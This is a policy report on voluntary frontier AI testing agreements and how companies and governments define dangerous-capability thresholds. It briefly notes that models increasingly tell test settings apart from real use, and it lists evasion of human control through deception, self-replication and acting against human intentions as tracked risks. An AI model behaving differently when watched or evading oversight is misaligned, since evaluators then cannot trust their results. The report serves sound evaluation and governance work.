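# Voluntary Testing Agreements for Frontier AI and the Definition of Dangerous Capability

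## What a definition of dangerous capability contains, and what the agreements ask for

Under voluntary testing agreements for frontier AI, the companies that build the most capable AI models let governments or other outsiders test them for dangerous capabilities, or promise to run such tests themselves, usually before release. Companies and governments have made a number of these agreements since 2023. A dangerous capability is something a model can do, or help a person do, that could cause severe harm. The usual example is helping to build a biological weapon, and another is breaking into well-defended computer networks.

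The agreements raise the questions of whether they have produced a shared definition of what makes a model dangerous and whether they lead to binding rules. Binding rules are statutes, regulations or orders that carry a legal duty and a penalty. Answering these questions requires some background, starting with what a frontier model is.

A frontier model is, roughly, a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current AI can do. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe frontier systems as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks, but that description alone would cover a great many models, so testers need a narrower criterion. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025,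 spent its first year testing systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art. It suggests using the amount of computation used in training as a rough guide to which systems those are, but concedes that this could miss other risky systems. Regulators have also used training computation. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and that a US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. These thresholds help identify models worth testing but don't establish whether any of them is dangerous.

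### How evaluators test a model before release

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of a model for dangerous capabilities before its developer releases it. UK AISI uses four methods. The one that takes the fewest resources is a set of questions and short tasks that software marks automatically. In an agent evaluation, the model gets tools and works through a long task, such as finding a hidden "flag" on a target computer. In expert red-teaming, specialists either work through the steps of a particular crime with the model or give it a broad goal and watch how far it gets. Human uplift studies compare how well people do harmless tasks with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. An automated round takes a few days and a full expert assessment takes several weeks, so to save effort the institute plans to run the slow methods only when the quick ones find something worrying.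 UK AISI lists a risk of this approach among its open problems: if a quick test misses a capability, evaluators may not look further.

An evaluator's access limits what it can find out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access opens all the internals and lets the evaluator retrain the model. Outside evaluators often get black-box access for a few days. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, too little time for an uplift study, which takes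 several weeks by UK AISI's own timings. Such limits can produce a false negative, in which evaluators miss a dangerous capability that the model has.

Developers have reasons to limit access. Deeper access makes it easier for secrets to leak or for someone to misuse an unprotected model, and it takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards common in other industries could probably deal with these problems. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access is still at the developer's discretion, and evaluators face very low query limits and models that change in the middle of a test. A report by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert for the British think tank RUSI finds no agreed vocabulary for access and wide variation between agreements, according to the trade site Compare the Cloud's summary, *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

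Testing also involves drawing out everything a model can do, which the field calls elicitation. A model may answer a plain question poorly but succeed with better instructions, a command line and ten attempts. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, cites research that found such techniques improve performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computation in training. A failed test therefore shows only that the model did not succeed with the help it was given. Evaluators can also overestimate a model's ability if they tune their methods on the same tasks they later use for scoring. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, which further complicates testing.

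Evaluators also want to test models with the safeguards off, because a released model usually refuses dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have complied. The US standards agency NIST states in its May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that developers frequently give its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, until June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute) models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing these models measures what they can do. Measuring how much of that capability an ordinary user could access requires a different test, one of the safeguards.

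An agreement to allow all this is voluntary when no court or regulator can enforce the agreement itself. Breaking one may still damage a developer's reputation or lose it a government's goodwill, but a developer who hands over the model late, or withholds the version without safeguards, breaks no law. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended this arrangement but declined to rule out a statute.

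The agreements also differ in what they promise. NIST's announcement covers testing before and after release, joint research and work in classified settings, but it sets no level of ability at which a model would count as dangerous. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 agreed to set such levels themselves. Models can therefore be tested extensively without a definition of dangerous capability, and companies that do define it need not share a common test.

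### The five parts

A complete definition of dangerous capability has a domain, a threshold, a test, a cut-off and a consequence. This report uses that five-part division to compare the cases, but it is not taken from any agreement or statute.

| Part | What it settles | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | The kind of harm | Cyberattack | Cyberattack |
| Threshold | The written description of the level of ability that counts as dangerous | "Can break into a defended network with little human help" | "Can carry out an intrusion on a defended network largely unaided" |
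| Test | The tasks and the procedure | Ten runs on a simulated company network | The same ten runs |
| Cut-off | The result that counts as reaching the threshold | 1 success in 10 | 5 successes in 10 |
| Consequence | What the developer must then do | Release to vetted customers only | Release to vetted customers only |

Suppose a model breaks into the network in 3 runs out of 10. Developer A must restrict it to vetted customers, but Developer B may sell the same model to anyone. Both can truthfully say that they restrict models able to break into defended networks, and someone who read only their policies would conclude that they agree.

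Chance also affects whether a model reaches a cut-off. If the model's true success rate is 3 in 10 and the runs are independent, it will reach A's cut-off in about 97 per cent of such tests (1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>) and B's in about 15 per cent. A weaker model that succeeds 1 time in 10 will, by chance, stay below A's cut-off in roughly a third of tests. The number of runs matters as much as the number of successes. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 100 has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success in ten runs and a 63 per cent chance in a hundred. A cut-off can therefore be interpreted only alongside its test. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, object to yes-or-no cut-offs for similar reasons and prefer probabilities. They have a point about measurement, but a developer must still decide whether to restrict a model,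 and that decision requires a cut-off.

In practice, agreement is easiest to find on the domains at the top of the table. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, sees consensus emerging on three: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattack and advanced autonomous behaviour (a model that acts against human intentions, or takes over AI research itself). There is less agreement on thresholds. Jackson and colleagues find them full of undefined words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant". Thresholds also describe an ability, where other industries would state a risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that US aviation rules cap the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour, while a typical AI threshold contains neither a likelihood nor a quantity of harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) add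 in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has reached a threshold.

UK AISI, one of the better-equipped testers in the world, wrote in *Early lessons* that it aimed "eventually" to fix in advance which results would count as above each threshold. What a developer must do when a result crosses a threshold also needs to be fixed in advance, or the developer can decide after seeing the result. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends categories that state ahead of time which measures follow at each level of risk. The measures in developers' published policies vary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some policies go as far as deleting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), while others stop at pausing development.

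### Compared with what, and in whose hands

Two developers could match on every row of the table and still measure different things, because how much a model helps depends on what it is compared with. Uplift is the extra ability a model gives a person over a stated baseline, often internet search alone. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already make possible. In another invented case, 10 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory-planning exercise with internet search, 30 with the best model already on sale, and 35 with a new model. The new model's uplift is 25 points over search, and its gain over the existing model is 5. If the limit is 10 points, the new model counts as dangerous when compared with search but not when compared with the existing model. If four more models follow, each 5 points better than the last, none exceeds the limit against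 its predecessor, but 55 out of 100 novices can then complete the exercise.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". The literature uses the term "marginal risk" inconsistently. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies it to the risk added over a world without language models, which is nearly the opposite baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four baselines: human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers are inconsistent about which one they mean.

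There is a reasonable case for measuring what a model adds, since people committed cyberattacks long before chatbots existed. For such harms, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that a threshold refer to the absolute increase that AI causes, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks. There is also a case for using rivals' models as the baseline, since withholding a model may protect hardly anyone if an equally capable one is already on the market without safeguards. Williams and colleagues reply that a company seldom knows enough about a competitor's model or its safeguards to make that judgement, and that some harms grow with the number of users, whichever model came first. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that models whose weights anyone can download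 cannot be recalled, so each one raises the baseline permanently. Comparison with rivals might be defensible for a single release decision, but it is a poor component of a shared definition because the definition would change whenever anybody released a model.

Who receives the help matters just as much. A model that explains standard laboratory technique may greatly extend what a novice can do but teach a trained virologist nothing. The virologist could save months of work if a model spotted the flaw in an original design, which a novice would not know how to use. Jackson and colleagues criticize cyber thresholds for often leaving open whether the attacker is a beginner or an expert. The choice also affects the test, because prompts for a novice scenario should read like ones a novice would write. UK AISI suggests taking them from recorded sessions with real novices.

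### What would count as an answer

If two developers sign an agreement and their definitions grow more alike, the agreement may or may not be the cause. Both developers face the same threats, read each other's policies and perhaps expect the same law. The first safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers set their thresholds, predate the Seoul commitments. The Frontier Model Forum dates them to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI issued theirs, and more than a dozen firms followed after signing the commitments. The commitments may well have spread the practice, but some of those firms might have copied the leaders anyway.

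Better evidence of causation would be a change that signatories made soon after signing, that comparable non-signatories did not make, and that concerned the part of the definition the agreement covered. A test or number that first appeared in joint work with a government institute and then in a company's own policy would be better still. If practices diverged again after an agreement lapsed, it would be hard to find another explanation. Similar wording is the weakest evidence. Anterola and colleagues find that the major companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons are close in meaning, and call the convergence "only textual".

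The question about law needs separate treatment because voluntary agreements could shape the law without producing a shared definition. A legislature might copy an agreement's definition into a statute, which would be good evidence that the agreement led to the statutory definition. It might equally require every developer to publish and follow its own thresholds. That would make voluntary practice a legal duty but leave the definitions as different as before.

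The best argument for expecting shared definitions is that joint testing is hard without them. When two institutes test the same model and get different results, they have to find out whether the model varied or whether they gave it different tools, more attempts or easier tasks. The obvious remedy is to agree on these conditions beforehand. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access, as the AI Security Institute announced at the time. The British institute has also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, partly to help with coordination. People who run the same software on the same tasks already have part of a common measure.

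The opposing argument is that developers are less likely to sign an agreement with an exact cut-off. Each developer has its own tests and release schedule, and an exact cut-off will hurt whichever company's model reaches it first. Since signing is voluntary, a company is likely to refuse if the text threatens its next product. The phrase "significant assistance" does not threaten any particular company. Competition also discourages strict definitions. Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company adopts a weaker trigger, others come under pressure to match it.

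These arguments apply to different parts of the definition, so both could be right. Joint testing mostly affects the test, and only the people who do the testing have to agree on it. The cut-off and the consequence determine whether a product ships, so a developer has the most reason to keep its own practice on those two parts.

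## The 2023 White House commitments and the first reporting rule

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had accepted eight voluntary commitments on AI. Most of the eight concern other matters, such as watermarks on AI-generated images, but testing comes first in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). For every major public release of a new model within the document's scope, the companies promised internal and external red-teaming, by their own staff and by independent experts. They would give "significant attention" to five areas:

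- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model that makes weapons easier to develop, acquire or use
- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- the effects of tool use and interaction between systems, including control of physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

In *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), the privacy group EPIC summarized the pledge as pre-deployment testing. The preamble to the commitments does put testing before release, but the numbered commitment sets no minimum length for the tests, doesn't define a bad result, and doesn't require companies to hold back a model that produces one. The companies also promised to publish the results of adversarial tests of each model's "fitness for deployment", but the document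 doesn't define what would make a model unfit.

The commitments that mention particular models were also narrow in scope. They applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, so a company whose new model only matched GPT-4 had not committed to red-team it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to the signatory's own most advanced model. That extended the commitments to companies behind the leaders, but overall power is still a poor guide to danger, since a model can be weaker than its predecessor in most respects and better at virology.

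The commitments left much open because nobody knew how to reliably measure the dangerous capabilities that the companies had promised to look for. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, wrote in the think tank's collection of reactions, CNAS (2023), that there was "currently no straightforward way to identify the full extent of dangerous capabilities". The companies also agreed to set up or join a forum that would develop shared standards, which postponed the problem.

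### The Bletchley Park statement

Governments took up the same problem at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where ten countries and the European Union met the leading developers on 2 November 2023. The developers included Mistral AI and xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants agreed that evaluators should test frontier models for harmful capabilities before and after deployment. Governments accepted a role in seeing that outsiders evaluated the models developed in their countries, and planned to share the results where they safely could. A UK government press release presented this as a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models solely to the companies.

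That was an advance on July, when each company could choose its own outside tester. Still, no company promised in the statement to hand over a model, and the governments would invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". The Bletchley participants also named vaguer domains, replacing July's weapons, vulnerabilities and self-replication with national security, the safety of the population and significant societal harms. Neither text contained a threshold or a test. The participants would work towards shared testing methods and develop shared standards "in due course", and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute as its own contribution.

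### Executive Order 14110

Three days before the Bletchley statement, President Biden had signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which did define the models that worried the government, calling them "dual-use foundation models". Such a model was trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from data without human labels), had at least tens of billions of parameters and could be used in a wide range of contexts. It also showed, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health or safety.

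The order gave three examples of such performance: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets; and evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards.

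This is a threshold, and for weapons it even specifies who receives the help. But it doesn't quantify "substantially", "powerful" or "high levels", and the minimum number of parameters would exclude a small model with the same abilities.

The order's reporting duty includes a second list of capabilities. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, developers had to report any tests they had run on the four subjects in this list. The table compares both of the order's lists with the one from July.

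| July 2023 commitments | Order's definition | Order's interim reporting list |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological weapons | The same, plus nuclear weapons; help to non-experts | Biological weapons only; help to non-state actors |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and operational use | Powerful offensive operations through automated discovery and exploitation | Finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits |
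| Tool use, including control of physical systems | Not listed | Use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events |
| Self-replication | Not listed | Self-replication or propagation |
| Societal risks such as bias | Not listed | Not listed |
| Not listed | Evasion of human control through deception or obfuscation | Not listed |

The reporting list follows the order of the July list and omits only one whole item, societal risks. The definition differs more from the July list, but its three capabilities are only examples, so a model that could copy itself might still have qualified. Terms from a voluntary text had become part of a binding order in a little over three months.

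That is weak evidence that the agreement led to the order. The same administration issued both, and it announced in July that it was developing an executive order, according to *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in the policy database AGORA. The companies' consent may have made the list easier to impose, but officials might equally have chosen the list before the companies agreed to it.

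The reporting duty was based on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Act to make developers report their training plans, the ownership and protection of their models' weights, and their red-team results. The duty did not require anyone to delay a release or add a safeguard.

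The order relied on the amount of computation to determine who had to report. Until Commerce set other technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters, with a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, also had to report them. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about eleven and a half days. The lower threshold for biological data was the only one that depended on a domain.

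Commerce sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would require companies to notify the department each quarter of any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. The department estimated that this threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" and that between zero and 15 companies were above the limits for models and clusters.

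Under the proposed rule, a developer's duty to report did not depend on whether its model could help with a weapon or an attack. The rule also did not set a common test. The order had tied red-team results to NIST's guidance, but Commerce proposed to ask for results from "relevant" red-teaming without specifying which red-teaming was relevant. It would have kept the answers confidential, so developers could not have used them to compare their methods. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version.

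### Revocation and what survived it

President Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025 through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), along with dozens of other Biden-era orders and memoranda, and told his advisers to review what agencies had done under them. Three days later he ordered a review to identify actions taken under the AI order that conflicted with his own AI policy. The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) reported that lawyers were still assessing the full effect. The revocation withdrew the instruction to collect reports but did not change the underlying statute.

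The trigger of 10<sup>26</sup> operations survived in the AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce had issued a few days before the change of government. The rule required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the rule's computing threshold as a proxy for capability that the repealed order had also used. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, puts the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations but notes that closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were exempt even above it. The limit on which closed models needed a licence would therefore have moved with each better open model.

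In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would not enforce the export rule, which does not govern testing. A year later, GAO decided that this announcement was itself a rule subject to congressional review, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the export rule was still legally in effect.

### Whether the companies kept the commitments

Nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments. The companies had said they intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Wang and colleagues examined how well the signatories, which numbered 16 after Apple joined in July 2024, had fulfilled them.

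Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text, and searched the companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024 for evidence on each. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments. The same ambiguity would have left the 16 companies plenty of room to interpret the commitments differently.

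Companies scored 53 per cent on average, with OpenAI first at 83 and Apple last at 13. The average for red-teaming was only 35 per cent. Seven companies gave adequate evidence of internal red-teaming, and eight gave adequate evidence of external red-teaming. Two, OpenAI and Anthropic, gave adequate evidence that they had covered all the listed risks. Five companies published safety evaluations.

Even awarding the credit for covering every risk required some judgement. Amazon didn't receive it because the researchers found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or tool use. When they explained why Anthropic did, they mentioned national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not self-replication or tool use, although elsewhere they credited Anthropic with evaluations of autonomous replication.

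A company with a low score may still have acted. Adobe red-teamed its image generator, Firefly, but got no point because it was unclear which risks it had covered. Wang and colleagues also caution that only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish what they did. This caution is too strong for testing, because under the first commitment the companies also promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in public reports. Companies that stayed silent about testing therefore at least partly broke that promise.

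Some high scores mean little, such as the 92 per cent average for watermarking, which is high partly because companies that made no audio or images received the points automatically. The average for protecting model weights is also inconsistent, at 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the main text. Palantir accounts for the whole difference, because it is listed with a score of zero in one place and full marks in another.

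The study's larger limit is that it cannot show that the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better suited the early signatories' business practices, in which case signing would reflect good practice more than cause it. They also describe an earlier inquiry by *MIT Technology Review*, which questioned the first seven companies a year after they signed. Six replied, and the magazine found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information.

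### What was shared and what was binding

Biological weapons and cyberattack are the only domains common to the July commitments and both lists in the order. The Bletchley participants agreed on headings broad enough to include them. The companies did not agree on a threshold for dangerous capability. The only description of one was the government's, in the order, and it lapsed when the order did. Each developer chose its own tests. The only numerical cut-off was an amount of computation, which determined who had to report and was not a measure of whether a model was dangerous.

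Neither the 2023 commitments nor the reporting rule that followed could keep a model off the market. Signatories agreed to report publicly on their testing, which the White House called "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The later rule was binding and required the largest developers to report on their testing to the government confidentially, but it lasted less than fifteen months.

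## The Seoul commitments and the thresholds companies wrote for themselves

In May 2024 the companies agreed to define for themselves which test results would count as dangerous, which their 2023 promises to test for dangerous capabilities had left undefined. Britain and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May, and 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai as signatories. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* adds Meta and xAI. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

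According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with the thresholds at which it would deem a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated, and the steps it would take to stay below them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep the risk below the thresholds, and to release the details before the next summit, which France was to host in early 2025. The White House commitments had not obliged any company to hold back a model, so on paper this was a considerable advance.

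The commitments concern intolerable risk, but most companies responded with thresholds for capability. In a typical framework, the developer describes an ability, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen. Once a model has that ability, the developer must add safeguards. It then judges whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and must stop if it is not.

Each signatory makes that judgement alone, probably in part because nobody had a common threshold to offer. An exact common limit might also have deterred some companies from signing. As the summit ended, 27 countries agreed to start developing shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. That work has gone slowly, and in January 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported that nobody had published an authoritative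 and universally accepted set of thresholds.

### Which frameworks came first

Three of the best-known frameworks are older than the Seoul commitments. The dates below come from Anthropic's version history, OpenAI's account, Google DeepMind's (2024) announcement, and the list of twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| Date | Event |
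|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments |
| Later | Magic, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI publish frameworks |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes all twelve frameworks as following the summit, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published an earlier version before it. Signing cannot have caused Anthropic or OpenAI to write a framework, since both had one months earlier. The summit may have led Google DeepMind to publish sooner, because its framework appeared only four days beforehand, when Google presumably knew what it was about to sign.

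The dates are better evidence for the companies that followed. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI published their first frameworks after promising them at Seoul. Jackson and colleagues cite 2025 editions for all seven, which fits a deadline early that year, although some companies may have issued earlier drafts. They also count Magic and Nvidia as signatories, though neither is in the press lists from May 2024. If that is right, every company on METR's list has signed.

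This is roughly what one would expect if signing led companies to publish, but the signatories were mostly large or ambitious developers, which were the most likely to write such policies anyway. Magic's policy dates from 2024, so Magic may have published it before joining. Signing also didn't lead every company to publish. METR's list, which it updated in December 2025, has no entry for IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai.

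The timing is another reason not to assume that the Seoul commitments shaped the content of the leading companies' thresholds. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how Anthropic's original policy already defined capability levels, matched each with safeguards, and committed the company to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place. Those are the main elements of what companies promised at Seoul eight months later. The commitments probably helped to spread a practice that the leading companies had invented.

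### What the twelve policies have in common

METR looked for shared elements in the twelve policies without grading them. Anterola and colleagues report that all twelve contain some accountability mechanism, nine contain capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting deployment, nine specify how often the company will evaluate its models, and eight state conditions for halting development.

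Adoption is high for a practice about two years old, but a quarter of the policies lack capability thresholds and a third lack a condition for halting development. Thresholds and a readiness to stop were the core of the Seoul promise. Some of the policies without capability thresholds may set limits on outcomes instead.

METR also notes that each policy is unique, and the cyber thresholds that Jackson and colleagues collected differ, even though all of the companies could say they had addressed cyberattack. Amazon's threshold is "material uplift" to a moderately skilled attacker, beyond what public research and tools provide. Microsoft has one level for low- to medium-skilled attackers and a higher one that also covers experts. Magic, unusually, uses numbers, such as a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert to discover a new software flaw. Meta starts from outcomes, such as the fully automated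 takeover of a well-protected corporate network. xAI had no cyber threshold and relied on training its model to refuse. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but had not specified a threshold.

### The thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The table compares the three companies whose thresholds Anterola and colleagues reproduced in July 2026. The Anthropic column follows a later text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The OpenAI column follows the second version of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. For the lower AI research threshold, it relies on the account in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter AI Lab Watch. OpenAI calls its lower and upper levels "High" and "Critical".

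| | Anthropic, v3.4 | Google DeepMind, v3.0 | OpenAI, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, lower level | "Significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" | "Uplift" to "low to medium resourced actors", with additional expected harm "at severe scale" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors creating known threats |
| Biological and chemical weapons, upper level | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that novel weapons require | None | Enable an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or complete the whole engineering cycle unaided |
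| Cyberattack, lower level | None | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks", with additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
| Cyberattack, upper level | None | None | Develop exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems unaided, or carry out novel attacks given only a goal |
| Automated AI research | Replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or "double the rate of progress" | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | High: a strong mid-career assistant for every researcher. Critical: a new model generation in "1/5th the wall-clock time" |

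Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) explains in an update to its earlier announcement that this version added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, reports that the company also merged its domains for misalignment and AI research, so the last row is the most likely to have changed.

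#### Biological and chemical weapons

The lower biological thresholds match most closely. All three describe a model that gives substantial help to people without great expertise or means. The match is still loose, because Google DeepMind refers to an attacker's resources while the others refer to training. Anterola and colleagues infer a similar level of expertise from the reference to resources, but an attacker with few resources could be a trained virologist.

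Anthropic finds its lower threshold hard to apply. In the system card (the safety document released with a model) for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". Since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it has provisionally assumed, as a precaution, that its leading models pass it. OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5 as High while saying that it lacked "definitive evidence". Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was below its threshold. These were different models, so the judgements need not conflict, but an outsider cannot tell from them whether Gemini was less capable or Google DeepMind was stricter about what counts as reaching the threshold.

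The companies differ more on the upper threshold. Google DeepMind has no equivalent in version 3.0. OpenAI has one but has not published an evaluation based on it, according to Anterola and colleagues. Anthropic's threshold previously covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In the Opus 4.7 system card, the company conceded that, on a very literal reading, many existing models already provided significant help of this kind. It said this reading did not match the risk it had in mind and indicated that it would probably revise the text.

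Anthropic revised the higher threshold on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3. Under the current wording, in version 3.4, a model reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, could use it for work that would require one of a few hundred leading specialists if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. The revision made the threshold harder to reach by requiring a model to replace an expert rather than only help significantly, but easier to reach by requiring a weapon capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 rather than far beyond it. Anthropic did not change the wording of the lower threshold, which it had called hard to judge.

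#### Cyberattack

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Anterola and colleagues classify Google DeepMind's as a threshold on outcomes, because a model reaches it by adding to expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the probability of success times the harm per success. A model that can run an attack from start to finish, but is available only to a few vetted security firms, has reached OpenAI's High level. It may still be below Google DeepMind's threshold, because it may add very few attacks and so very little expected harm.

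Researchers don't entirely agree on this classification. Jackson and colleagues place Google DeepMind with the companies that use capability thresholds and treat Meta as the exception. Google DeepMind's text uses "uplift" and "expected harm" in the same sentence, so either reading is defensible.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, so it does not commit the company to act when a model's cyber abilities reach a given level. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic described destructive cyber abilities that might pose serious risks, but wrote that neither the threshold nor the safeguards were clear yet. It dropped the category in version 3.0 and has not restored it in four later revisions. The company still evaluates cyber abilities, and Jackson and colleagues note that its separate Frontier Compliance Framework contains risk tiers for cyber offence but does not explicitly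 link them to thresholds.

Of the three companies, only OpenAI has an upper cyber level. It used that level in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. A competitor with an equally capable model would have had no corresponding level to announce.

#### Automated AI research

Two of the definitions for AI research are worded quite differently but can require nearly the same amount of extra progress. OpenAI's Critical level requires progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for "several months". Anthropic's requires twice the normal pace, which the company explains as two years' progress in one. Anterola and colleagues compare the extra progress each implies. Twelve months at double speed yield 24 months of normal progress, and three months at five times the speed,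 for example, yield 15, so both add 12 months.

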